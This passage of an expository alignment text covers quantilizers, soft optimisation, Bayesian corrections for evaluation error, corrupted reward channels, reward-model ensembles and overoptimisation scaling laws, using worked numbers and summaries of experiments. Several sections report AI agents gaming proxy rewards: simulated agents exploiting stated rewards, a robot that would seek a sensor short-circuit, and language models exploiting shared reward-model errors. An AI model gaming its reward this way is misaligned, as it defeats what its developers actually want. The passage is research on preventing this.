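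Suppose the agent in the running example has a trusted distribution that puts half its probability on the ten familiar plans and spreads the other half evenly over the million unfamiliar ones. About 1.3% of the unfamiliar plans have evaluations above 5, so together they hold about 0.63% of the total probability. With q = 0.1, these plans take up the first 0.63 percentage points of the top 10%, and familiar plans fill the rest. The agent therefore picks a familiar plan about 94% of the time and gets about 4.8 on average.

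| q | Picks that are familiar plans | Average evaluation | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.5 | 99% | 5.01 | 4.95 |
| 0.1 | 94% | 5.05 | 4.76 |
| 0.01 | 37% | 5.49 | 2.56 |
| 0.005 | 0% | 5.96 | 1.19 |
| Close to 0 | 0% | 10.89 | 2.18 |

The quantilizer also handles rare, enormous errors well. With q = 0.1, it picks the unfamiliar plan, which is rated 1,000 but worth −100, only about once in 200,000 choices. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it.

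*Embedded Agency* also warns that performance seems to improve as designers lower q, until the agent fails, possibly without warning. In the table, the average evaluation rises every time q falls, so a developer who sees only the evaluations will keep lowering it. But the true value peaks near q = 0.5 and has fallen by about three quarters when q reaches 0.005.

The result depends even more on the trusted distribution. A uniform distribution is easy to write down, but nobody has a reason to trust it. It gives every plan the same probability, so the ten familiar plans make up only a hundred-thousandth of the total. The top 1% then consists entirely of unfamiliar plans rated above about 5.2, and the agent gets about 1.2 on average, which is worse than the 2.2 it would get by maximising.

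The usual suggestion for a better base distribution is human behaviour. People do cause disasters, but designers know roughly how often. However, a quantilizer based on human behaviour has trouble with tasks that people seldom manage, because the limit on each plan's probability applies to good plans as well as bad ones. If people would find a working cure for a disease once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will find it at most once in 100,000. To find it reliably, the designers would have to set q near one in a million, and the agent could then do up to a million times as much expected harm as a person. One critic considered the whole idea a failure for this reason, arguing that a quantilizer is little more than a maximiser restricted to strategies with very short descriptions.

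Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee too. If an agent makes ten choices with q = 0.1 each time, some sequences of choices can become ten billion times more likely than under the trusted distribution. The designers could bring the factor back to ten by treating all ten choices as one plan and letting the agent pick once. But they would then need a trusted distribution over whole sequences, and the agent would have to decide in advance how to respond to every development.

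A quantilizer might also hand its work to a maximiser, as Armstrong feared a satisficer would. MIRI replies that maximising may be a good way to satisfice but isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. If people would hardly ever delegate a task to a maximiser, the quantilizer will seldom do so either. However, *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep its own method when it improves itself or builds other agents. The guarantee doesn't cover what its successor does.

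The wiki entry *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. A rough version is simple to build when q is not too small. The agent draws ten plans from the trusted distribution and takes the one with the highest evaluation. The chance that any given plan is among the ten is at most ten times its probability under that distribution, so the bound on harm is the same as for an exact quantilizer with q = 0.1. For q near one in a million, the agent would have to draw and evaluate about a million plans.

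### Harm and benefit that the evaluation leaves out

Taylor's bound assumes that whatever the evaluation leaves out can only make a plan worse. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines what happens without this assumption. Human demonstrations may include actions with large benefits that nobody wrote into the utility function. A quantilizer drops these actions if they are rated low, and the loss could be enormous. If the omitted effects could be arbitrarily good or bad, only copying human behaviour exactly gives any guarantee. If the possible harm is limited but the possible benefit isn't, the best guarantee comes from either copying people or maximising, and a quantilizer's is worse.

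Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the stated reward differed from the true one. In the first, a car had to drive out of a valley, but its stated reward was how far right it was. In the second, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but its stated reward was how far it leaned. The third was a pinball game in which a player could score endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers, but doing so reduced the true reward. Carey trained the quantilizers to imitate the human demonstrations with the highest stated rewards.

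The maximisers exploited the stated reward in all three tasks and did badly by the true one. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, and the robot leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers did better than the maximisers every time. Plain imitation of all the demonstrations was harder to beat. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly outperformed it at hopping, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. Pinball was the only task in which the theory gave quantilizers a guarantee. The abstract's statement that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore too generous, since imitation was one of the baselines. The experiments support giving up full maximisation more than they support quantilizers in particular. (*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies quantilizing agents whose reward signal is sometimes wrong.)

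### Matching the search to the accuracy of the evaluation

*Soft optimisation* covers methods that favour highly rated plans without always taking the top one. Jeremy Gillen's *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* proposes that an agent should know how reliable its evaluations are and limit its search accordingly, so designers would calculate q instead of guessing it.

The calculation follows from Taylor's bound. Let ε be the average size of the evaluation error, counting errors in either direction, for plans drawn from the trusted distribution. If evaluation error takes the place of harm in the bound, the average error of the plans that the quantilizer picks is at most ε/q. So

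average true value ≥ average evaluation − ε/q

A smaller q raises the average evaluation but also the possible error, and the agent chooses the q that makes the right-hand side largest. In the running example, the errors on unfamiliar plans have an average size of 1.6 and the familiar plans have none, so ε is 0.8. The guaranteed value is 1.7 at q = 1, 3.4 at q = 0.5 and −2.9 at q = 0.1. The best of these settings is 0.5, which also gives the highest average true value in the table. The guarantee is pessimistic, since the agent actually gets 4.95 at that setting.

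Designers can estimate ε by testing the evaluation on plans drawn from the trusted distribution, which is much easier than making the evaluation right about every possible plan. Gillen suggests using a *generalisation bound*, a result from learning theory that gives an upper limit on how much worse a trained model does on new cases than on its training data, provided both come from the same distribution. One reader of *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* objected that classical learning theory wrongly predicts that large neural networks will fail on new cases. An estimate of ε based on such a bound could therefore be far too high, and the agent would then search much less than it safely could.

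Another reader pointed out that the agent will still favour overrated plans to some extent. Gillen agreed, but expects the amount of overrating to stay constant as the evaluation improves and the agent searches harder. The AI Safety Camp team adds that a kind of soft optimisation is already common in machine learning. Stochastic gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks, adjusts a network in small steps based on random samples of data. With a fixed step size, it hovers around the best solution and rarely gets close to it in a network with very many parameters. However, developers usually change the step size during training. A training method that stops short of its best solution can also still produce an agent that maximises.

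### Stopping when things get worse

Neth suggests a different limit, which he calls "chill optimization". The designers build the best proxy they can and let the agent maximise it. They watch whether true value is rising or falling, even if they can't measure it exactly, and stop the agent when it falls. Then they look for a better proxy and start again.

In his example of happiness and beauty, people start with 3 units of each. A robot that maximises happiness can raise it to about 3.58 without reducing beauty, which brings the total from 6 to 6.58. If people stop the robot there, the total is close to the best possible, which is 6.64. If they don't notice that beauty is declining until happiness has reached 4.2, beauty has already fallen to about 0.7 and the total to 4.9.

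Neth does not claim that this method finds the best state or even improves on the starting point, because true value may fall immediately. He thinks it is plausible for public policy, where governments can abandon a measure that has stopped working. Using it with an AI system also requires that people can switch the system off. They may notice harm late or blame it on the wrong cause, for example by blaming a useful system for the effects of a natural disaster. The method also works only when harm arrives gradually, because people cannot stop an irreversible plan halfway once an agent has committed itself to it.

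### What maximisers can say in reply

A developer who limits an agent's search may lose business to one who doesn't, even if the limited agent does better. In the running example, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 gets 4.8 and the maximiser gets 2.2, but customers and investors may see only the evaluations, which average about 5 for the quantilizer and 10.9 for the maximiser. The harm may also fall on other people or arrive years later. A reader of Gillen's proposal asked how developers would agree to limit the search power of their systems. Gillen has no full answer, but he sees soft optimisation as a temporary measure until the first very capable systems help researchers find a more lasting solution.

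A Bayesian would object that, if the agent's beliefs are correct, no random choice can do better on average than the plan with the highest posterior mean. In the running example, the Bayesian agent always takes a familiar plan and gets 5, while the quantilizer gets 4.8 because it sometimes takes an unfamiliar one. The Bayesian can add that the trusted distribution carries the information that familiar plans are safe, and that this information belongs in the agent's prior.

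The AI Safety Camp team accepts that maximising is best for an agent with ideal beliefs, but doubts that a real agent can have them. Priors are hard to specify, and exact Bayesian calculations are often impossible. A real agent therefore maximises expected utility according to approximate beliefs, so its beliefs are also a proxy. The team calls this a second-level Goodhart's law. Giving the agent beliefs about the errors in its beliefs would only move the problem up another level.

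Which agent does better depends on how far the Bayesian misjudges the size of its own errors. If it assumes a standard deviation of 1.5 when the true value is 2, it chooses the overrated plan and gets 2.2. The quantilizer doesn't use an estimate of the standard deviation, so it still gets 4.8.

An agent can also combine the two methods, and Gillen presents soft optimisation as an addition to other ways of learning what people value. Suppose the agent with the mistaken figure of 1.5 first shrinks its evaluations and then picks from the top 10% of the half-and-half distribution. It still shrinks them too little, but an unfamiliar plan now needs a raw evaluation above about 9.1 to outrank a familiar one. Only about 24 of the million unfamiliar plans score that high. The agent picks one of them about once in 8,000 choices, and its average is within a thousandth of 5.

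## Can an agent's uncertainty cover the errors in its own evaluations?

The Bayesian agent cut its top rating from 10.9 to 2.2 because it knew how widely the plans' true values and its own errors varied. If it is right about the spread of true values but thinks its errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 2, it values the top plan at 8.7 and chooses it over a sure 5, even though the plan is worth 2.2 on average.

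| Standard deviation the agent believes its errors have | Top-rated plan after shrinkage | What the agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.7 | The overrated plan |
| 1 | 5.4 | The overrated plan |
| 1.1 | 5.0 | Either |
| 1.5 | 3.4 | A familiar plan |
| 2 (correct) | 2.2 | A familiar plan |

The choice flips at a believed error of about 1.1, so the agent can underestimate its errors by almost half and still choose well. The earlier agent, which compared planning methods, had less margin for underestimating its errors. It needed a believed error of at least 1.64, because it treated any spread in its evaluations that it didn't attribute to error as real differences between the plans.

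### Learning the size of the errors

An agent can't tell from the spread of its evaluations how much of that spread is error. Suppose two explanations fit the spread equally well. In the correct one, the plans' true values have a standard deviation of 1 and the agent's errors have a standard deviation of 2. In the other, these figures are reversed. The top-rated plan is worth 2.2 under the correct explanation and 8.7 under the other. An agent that thinks the explanations are equally likely averages the two values, gets 5.4, and chooses the overrated plan. It has to be at least 57% confident in the correct explanation to choose well.

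The agent can become that confident by trying some plans and comparing the results with its evaluations. About ten such trials would usually settle which explanation is right.

Such trials help less if a few plans are much harder to judge than the rest. Suppose that for ten of the million plans, the errors have a standard deviation of 20. A hundred trials on randomly picked plans would have only about a one in a thousand chance of including any of these ten, so the agent would almost certainly conclude that its errors have a standard deviation of 2. But the highest rating among the ten averages about 31, which the agent shrinks to 6.2, still more than 5. In about two searches out of three, the agent picks one of these ten plans, which its trials probably didn't cover and whose true value averages about 0.1.

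### What Bayes' rule does not guarantee

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, once wrote that Bayesian reasoning defeats the regressional form of Goodhart's law, in which a proxy is the goal plus noise. He withdrew the claim in 2019 in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, which is partly a response to Armstrong. The proof that a Bayesian agent should not expect disappointment averages over the agent's own prior. If the prior is wrong, the agent can follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still find that a long series of its evaluations was consistently too high, and further updating may not remove the bias.

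Demski therefore asks for *calibration*, which he defines as meaning that no systematic correction, upwards or downwards, would improve the agent's estimates. If plans rated at about 10 have usually turned out to be worth 2, a calibrated agent will lower its estimate of the next one, whatever its theory of the plans implies. Bayesian learning has this property under realizability, when the truth is among the agent's hypotheses, but Demski wants a guarantee that doesn't depend on that assumption. He gives logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, as an example of learning that is well calibrated but that nobody has yet explained satisfactorily in Bayesian terms.

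A coin example shows how the two ideas are connected. Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads two times in three or one time in three. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the first hypothesis and each tail halves them. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails will usually differ by dozens, so the agent will be almost certain of one of these false hypotheses. With more tosses, it will eventually become just as certain of the other, then switch back. It will forecast heads with a probability near 67% or near 33%, when the right answer is always 50%. Anyone who kept a record of its forecasts could correct them, but the agent never will, because it doesn't consider the possibility that the coin is fair.

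Demski thinks real agents are in the same position. An agent is a small part of the world it tries to predict, so the world is far more complicated than any probability distribution the agent can use. Its hypotheses about human values have a further problem, because people may not have a single true utility function.

Demski accepts that maximising the average is best if the true utility function was drawn from the agent's distribution, or if the distribution captures exactly what the designers believe. But an actual system would have a prior that somebody wrote down and hoped was good enough. Demski doubts that a broader prior would be safe just because it gives the true utility function some probability.

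### Averaging over wrong utility functions

Demski asks why an average of several slightly wrong utility functions would be safe to maximise if a single one is not. The average is also a utility function, and it is probably slightly wrong too. It may be closer to the truth than any of its parts, so it may take a harder search to exploit its errors, but Demski sees this as a difference of degree.

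The hope is that averaging makes an agent hedge by favouring plans that do fairly well under every function it considers. Armstrong's robot did not hedge when it stayed in the left square, but an example in the discussion under the essay shows when an agent would. Suppose an agent thinks people are equally likely to want paperclips or staples, and a tonne of metal makes 1,000 of either. The agent could also make a hybrid that serves as both, but this might need more metal. A tonne of paperclips is worth 500 on average, so the agent will make hybrids only if a tonne makes more than 500 of them. If a hybrid takes more than twice as much metal as a paperclip or staple, the agent makes only paperclips or only staples, and has an even chance of producing nothing that people want.

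An agent may bring about the worst outcome for a utility function even when it gives that function a high probability. Suppose every function runs from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best, and the true one has a probability of 0.4. A plan that takes the true function from 1 to 0 lowers the probability-weighted average by 0.4. If the plan also takes all the others from 0 to 1, it raises the average by 0.6, so the agent carries it out. Only a probability above one half rules this out. The probabilities set the rate at which the agent trades one function against another, without reserving a share of the world for each.

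This is the worst case, and Demski concedes that the real one should be milder. The functions with high probability all had to fit the same evidence about people, so they should agree on a good deal, and a plan that is terrible for the true function will usually be bad for some of the others. A commenter made a similar point about causal mistakes. If designers are unsure which of several measures brings about what they want, a plan that achieves the goal will tend to raise most of them, while a plan that games one measure may raise only that one. The commenter also admitted that no mixture helps if the measures are bad enough. Nobody in the discussion proved how much agreement is needed, so it is hard to say how far an average can be trusted under a very thorough search.

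### Constructed values and steep losses

Armstrong agreed that his approach needs realizability, and thought he could get it by definition. He specifies a process that turns observations of people into a utility function, and defines the right utility function as whatever the process produces. That function is bound to be among the possibilities as long as the designers allow for enough of them. He added that designers need a process that will identify problems as they come up, so they needn't foresee every one.

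This gives the agent a target it can represent, but moves the risk to the design of the process. If the process misreads people, the agent can be certain of its result and still be wrong by the designers' standard, like Yudkowsky's agent that learns everything about a badly defined target. Demski replied that he hadn't fully absorbed the idea, but still expected that dropping the assumption that the truth is on the list would make the design more robust.

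Armstrong also replied that the threshold of one half holds only if the true utility rises and falls roughly in proportion to resources. People's values seem to involve steep losses, so that a world missing one important thing is nearly worthless. Suppose the true function has a probability of 0.4 and would fall by 1,000 if people lost such a thing, while the other functions could gain at most 10. In the weighted average, the loss counts for 400 and the gain for at most 6, so the agent leaves the thing alone. However, a false utility function would dominate in the same way if it attached an enormous loss to something harmless.

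He works through a larger example in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*. An agent has a budget of 1,000 to spend on raising 1,005 variables, all of which start at 0. Each variable rises to the square root of what the agent spends on it. People care about five known variables and about 100 of the other 1,000, but the agent doesn't know which 100.

If the agent maximises the average of the five known variables, it spends 200 on each, which raises them to about 14, and leaves everything else at 0. If it maximises the average of all 105 variables that people care about, it spreads its spending, because each unknown variable has a one-in-ten chance of mattering. This raises the known variables to about 8 and the unknown ones to about 0.8. Armstrong also makes some unknown variables much more expensive to raise, and the agent leaves those close to 0.

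Finally, he sets the utility to the lowest of the 105 variables, so that a world is only as good as its worst feature. When only a few variables are expensive, the agent mostly neglects them and gambles that people don't care about any of them. With 40 expensive variables, the chance that people care about at least one is about 99%, and the agent raises all 1,005 to the same level. The agent is still an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, but it behaves as cautiously as critics of maximisation want.

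Leaving a variable off the list of 1,005 still makes the whole result worth 0, because the agent keeps that variable at 0. Armstrong says that making the list is a serious challenge, and that an agent may not even know whether people want more or less of something. When a reader asked how the model deals with adversaries, he answered that it doesn't really deal with them.

His later *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* examines which mistakes in such a design matter. Some variables are things people want more of, some are things they can't do without, and some, such as suffering, become disastrous past a certain point. If the designers classify a necessity as something merely nice to have, the agent may trade it away. If they only misjudge how many variables in a category matter, the effect is usually small. So the designers can be vague about quantities, but they have to know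 which variables to include and which category each belongs to.

### Rewards that are sometimes false

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, a 2017 paper by Tom Everitt and colleagues, examines what an agent can learn if it knows that its reward signal is sometimes wrong. In the paper's model, the agent moves between states that each have a true reward between 0 and 1, but in corrupt states it observes a different reward. For example, a house robot might discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the highest possible reading. The paper measures an agent by its *regret*, which is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knew the truth from the start.

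Their first result is that if any pattern of corruption is possible, no agent can do well in every world:

1. Take any world, and imagine a mirror world in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r.
2. Choose the corruption in the mirror world so that the agent observes exactly the same rewards in both.
3. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves in the same way in both.
4. At each step, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1, so whatever it gains in one it loses in the other.

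Every agent's worst-case regret is therefore at least half of the greatest regret possible. The robot, for example, has no way to find out whether the shower reading is false and baking cakes is good, or the cake reading is false and the shower really is wonderful.

Everitt and colleagues then made the problem much easier by assuming that very few states are corrupt, that many states have high rewards, and that the agent can go to any state and stay there. Even so, a Bayesian agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward had the same worst-case regret as an agent that treats every observed reward as the true one. With 100 risky states, that regret was 0.99 per step out of a possible 1. The Bayesian agent visits every state and settles in the one that its prior and the observations favour. But the same observations also fit a world in which that state has the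 lowest true reward and another has the highest, and only two states need to be corrupt for this to happen.

The result is about the worst world that the assumptions allow. A Bayesian can reply that the agent considers that world unlikely and, if its prior is right, will do as well on average as any agent could. The theorem doesn't refute this, but it shows that treating rewards as evidence is not enough to protect an agent, because when the observations fit both a good state and a false reading, the agent has only its prior to decide between them.

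#### What richer information changes

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns about a state's reward only when it is in that state. So if a robot's reward sensor misreads in the shower, the robot gets no evidence that the reading is wrong. It could get that evidence if it were able to learn about one state while in another. For example, a robot in the kitchen could ask someone whether standing in the shower is useful.

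Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can then learn the true rewards if it can observe each state's reward either from at least one place known to be free of corruption or from more than twice as many places as could be corrupt. If at most one place is corrupt, for example, observations from three places are enough, because at least two must be right and the agent can take a majority vote. Under either condition, the Bayesian agent's average regret falls to zero over time.

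They expect stories about human life to meet the conditions, since an agent can hear a story about almost any situation from almost anywhere. They expect the same of careful human judgements that the agent receives in the laboratory. Watching people act is less reliable, because the agent mostly learns about the options available at that moment and might also misperceive the action.

The majority vote works because the errors depend on where the agent makes the observation. If the designers think cut glass is worth more than diamonds, they will give the same wrong answer wherever the agent asks, and more observations will not correct it. Everitt and colleagues say that handling mistakes of this kind probably requires different assumptions. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) tries the assumption that false rewards are "spiky" by some measure of distance between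 states.

#### How quantilizers did

For agents without richer information, Everitt and colleagues recommend a version of the quantilizer. It visits every state and then settles in one chosen at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold. If a fraction c of the states is corrupt and the easy conditions hold, a suitable threshold keeps its regret per step to at most

1 − (1 − √c)²

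With one state in a thousand corrupt, this is about 0.06, compared with nearly 1 for the Bayesian agent in its worst world. Random choice helps because corrupt states tend to be the ones an agent prefers. Softmax gives no such guarantee, because an agent that randomises over its actions will mostly end up in a corrupt state if most actions lead to one.

They tested this on a grid of 25 squares. One corrupt square showed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0, and one, two or four goal squares were worth 0.9 each. Every other square was worth 0.1. Each agent took a million steps in each of 100 runs.

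| Average true reward | 1 goal square | 2 goal squares | 4 goal squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Q-learning found the corrupt square and stayed there, which was worse than standing still on an empty one. The quantilizers usually did much better, but their results varied widely from run to run. With a single goal square and the highest threshold, they did worse than standing still. Good options have to outnumber corrupt ones for the method to work well. The experiment supports limiting the search, but it didn't test the main alternative, a Bayesian agent.

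### Reward models that disagree

Training a language model with a reward model poses the same problem in practice, and researchers have tried to estimate the reward model's uncertainty. A common method is to use an *ensemble*, a group of reward models trained with different random choices. When the models disagree about an output, at least some of them must be wrong, so researchers use the disagreement as a measure of uncertainty during training.

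In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared three ways of combining the scores of five reward models: taking the average, taking the lowest, and taking the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance. A larger reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the "true" preferences in place of people. They trained the five smaller models on those preferences, and in some runs they first reversed 25% of the preferences to imitate disagreement between human judges. They then trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters to achieve a high combined score.

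Taking the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models, or penalising disagreement among them, reduced overoptimisation, in which the reward keeps rising while true quality falls. These methods eliminated it when the language model generated many answers and returned the best-rated one. Eliminating it during reinforcement learning also required penalising the language model for moving away from its original behaviour. With an ensemble, a small penalty was enough and barely reduced quality, whereas a single reward model needed a penalty twenty times larger, and quality suffered. The best results therefore came from combining the ensemble's allowance for uncertainty with a limit on optimisation.

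The five reward models all started from the same pretrained network. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that sharing a pretrained network makes reward models too alike. They pretrained five networks from scratch, changing only the random seed, and trained each into a reward model five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out data like the training data, with a standard deviation of roughly one percentage point or less. They disagreed on the outputs that optimisation produced, and models from different pretraining runs disagreed most. Given 16 answers, two models from different runs gave their highest scores to different answers more than half the time.

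Reward models that shared a pretraining run tended to overrate the same outputs. Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs therefore worked better than ensembles whose members shared one, and both worked better than a single reward model. But no ensemble stopped the language model from exploiting errors that all the members made. Summaries became too short when the goal was factual accuracy and too wordy when the goal was quality, and a chat assistant came to answer in a few formulaic ways. In one case, every reward model gave a high score to a long reply that didn't answer the question.

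In the running example, suppose five evaluators rate each of the million unfamiliar plans. Each evaluator's error still has a variance of 4, of which 3 comes from mistakes all five share and 1 from the evaluator's own mistakes. The agent averages the five ratings and judges the average's accuracy by how much the ratings differ. Averaging reduces the individual part of the variance to 0.2 but leaves the shared part at 3, so the real error variance is 3.2. The agent believes it is 0.2, because shared mistakes don't make the ratings differ.

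The highest average rating is about 10. The agent shrinks it to 8.3 and takes the plan, which is really worth about 2.4. If all the errors had been independent, the highest rating would have been 6.5, and the agent would have shrunk it to 3.6 and taken a familiar plan. Using the lowest of the five ratings wouldn't protect the agent from shared errors, because the lowest is on average only about 1.2 below the mean. The spread of an ensemble's ratings reflects only where its evaluators differ, so the agent can't use it to detect errors they all make.

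Ensembles also require more memory and computing power with each member added. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) therefore proposes a measure of uncertainty that needs less of both and can be added to a single trained reward model. This measure has to come from the same network whose errors it is supposed to reveal, because there is no second model to compare against.

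These experiments are two or three years old, and the ensemble members had at most 3 billion parameters, so the size of the improvement may differ in current systems. Among the models that Eisenstein and colleagues tested, the larger ones still overrated what closely related models preferred. Maier and colleagues also argued in 2025, on theoretical grounds, that under strong enough optimisation, what the developer wants can become negatively correlated with the proxy, so that further gains on the proxy make the outcome worse for the developer.

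### Ranking plans by a lower estimate

Taking the lowest score in an ensemble is a simple form of *pessimistic planning*. A pessimistic agent ranks each plan by a lower estimate, a value that it thinks the plan will almost certainly reach, instead of by the plan's average value. If no plan is worth less than its lower estimate, the agent has a strong guarantee:

true value of the chosen plan ≥ its lower estimate ≥ lower estimate of any familiar plan

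The agent evaluates familiar plans exactly, so their lower estimate is 5, and whatever it chooses is worth at least 5 if no plan's lower estimate is too high. This condition has to hold for every plan at once, because a search will find any exception. Among a million normally distributed errors, the largest stays below 5.33 standard deviations in 95% of searches. With a standard deviation of 2, the agent therefore has to subtract 10.7 from every unfamiliar plan's rating. This lowers the top plan's rating from 10.9 to 0.2, so the agent chooses a familiar plan.

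But the agent has to know the standard deviation of its errors. If it believes the figure is 0.5, it subtracts only 2.7, gets 8.2, and takes the overrated plan. Its choice changes at a believed standard deviation of about 1.1, as it did for the agent that shrinks its evaluations. Combining the two methods gives more protection. An agent that first shrinks the rating and then subtracts 5.33 times the remaining uncertainty chooses correctly if it believes the standard deviation is above about 0.63, which is less than a third of the true figure.

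This margin also makes the agent reject some good plans. Suppose its errors really do have a standard deviation of 0.5. An unfamiliar plan rated 7 is then worth 5.6 on average, more than a familiar plan, but the agent rejects it because its lower estimate is only 4.3, even without shrinkage.

Armstrong's preference for putting caution into the probabilities applies here too. If there were a trillion trillion variables and only one were essential to people, an agent that plans for the worst possible utility function would have to protect all of them, no matter what it must give up, while an agent that averages could accept a tiny risk to each. He argues that if somebody proved a theorem about how much harm pessimism prevents, designers could use it to improve the average. He does accept a practical case for pessimism, because people may make mistakes by being too clever when they try to write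 down everything they value.

A reader gave him an example that is harder to handle by averaging. A driver must choose between several roads, some of which an enemy has mined. Say there are ten roads and one mine. If the driver thinks each road is equally likely to be mined, the risk is the same on all of them, so the driver might as well take the shortest. An enemy who can predict this will mine the shortest road. A driver who picks a road at random has only a one-in-ten chance of hitting the mine, wherever the enemy puts it. To find that strategy, the driver has to consider the worst place the mine could be, as a pessimist would. Demski had made the same point about adversarial errors, and thought that a full answer to Goodhart's law would have to explain why random choice, as in a quantilizer, seems to help.

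In 2020, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter described an idealised pessimistic agent. It keeps just enough of its most probable world models to make up a chosen share of the total probability, then follows the policy with the best worst-case reward across them. Such an agent would be reluctant to try anything new, so it can hand a decision over to a human mentor. Cohen and Hutter proved that if the agent is pessimistic enough, it will very probably never cause a kind of event that has no precedent. They also proved that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often. The proofs assume that the models the agent starts with include a true model of the world, and Demski doubts that this holds for any agent smaller than its world.

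## Does stronger planning exploit more errors or avoid more?

Cohen and Hutter's agent stays safe by handing decisions to a mentor. A more capable agent might not need one, depending on how its planning has improved. Considering more plans tends to make an agent exploit more evaluation errors, while evaluating each plan more accurately tends to help it avoid them.

### Wider search and better evaluation

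In the running example, if the agent doesn't correct for its errors, its results depend on how many unfamiliar plans it considers alongside the ten familiar ones worth 5.

| Unfamiliar plans considered | Average top evaluation among them | Chance that it exceeds 5 | What the agent gets on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 | 12% | 4.5 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 47% | 3.2 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 72% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | almost 100% | 1.4 |
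| 1,000,000 | 10.9 | almost 100% | 2.2 |

With ten unfamiliar plans among its options, the agent usually picks a familiar one and does well. With fifty, errors mislead it about half the time, and with a thousand or more, almost always.

The agent does worst when it considers about 400 unfamiliar plans, where it gets about 1.35. By then it almost never takes a familiar plan, so considering more unfamiliar ones only gives it a better one to pick. But it would need to consider roughly 10²⁸ plans to get back to 5.

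Suppose instead that the agent still considers a million plans but judges them better. If the standard deviation of its errors falls from 2 to 1, it gets 3.4 on average. If it falls to 0.5, the agent gets 4.4, about what it got with ten unfamiliar plans and the original errors. Cutting its errors to a quarter therefore roughly makes up for widening the search from ten plans to a million. An agent that improves in both ways may end up better or worse off, depending on which improvement is larger.

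### Optimising against a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested what happens when the search gets stronger and the evaluation stays fixed. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preference labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored its outputs with the gold model.

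They compared two ways of optimising. *Best-of-n* draws n answers from an unchanged language model and returns the one that the proxy rates highest. Reinforcement learning trains the language model itself to produce answers that the proxy rates highly. To measure how far either method had moved the answers from the original ones, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10.0 for 60,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores followed these curves:

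best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The constant α mostly determines how fast quality improves at first, and β determines how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α ÷ 2β and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance. This fall takes many more answers than the rise. If the score peaked at n = 100, it would not lose the whole gain until n reached about five million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

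Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β and reached higher gold scores, so better evaluation allowed more optimisation before quality fell. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

A larger language model made much less difference. Gao and colleagues compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, using the same proxy. The larger model wrote better answers from the start and gained less from optimisation. But its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. So the larger model neither exploited nor avoided the proxy's errors more than the smaller one did. The comparison covers only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues thought neither model was powerful enough to manipulate its evaluator deliberately.

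They attributed the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal error. Regressional error from independent normal noise could only slow the improvement, because a higher proxy score would still predict a higher gold score. But normal noise can also cause a decline if it affects some options more than others. In the running example, the agent's average falls from 4.5 to 1.4 as its search widens because only the unfamiliar plans are noisy.

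One remedy is to train a new reward model on fresh human judgements as the language model changes. For k rounds of retraining over the same total distance d, the reinforcement-learning formula predicts a final gold score higher by β × d × log k. Gao and colleagues derived this prediction from simplifying assumptions and did not test it.

The gold model is also only a stand-in. People may prefer answers that merely look good, and an experiment that treats the gold score as the truth cannot detect that.

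More recent work supports the general pattern in larger models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Their formula, which also accounts for how much preference data the proxy learned from, explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

### When more answers make the result worse

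Best-of-n is a particularly clear test of wider search, because the language model and the reward model both stay the same while n grows. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how much it can lose compared with a source of good answers. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the loss is at most

C ÷ n + ε × √n

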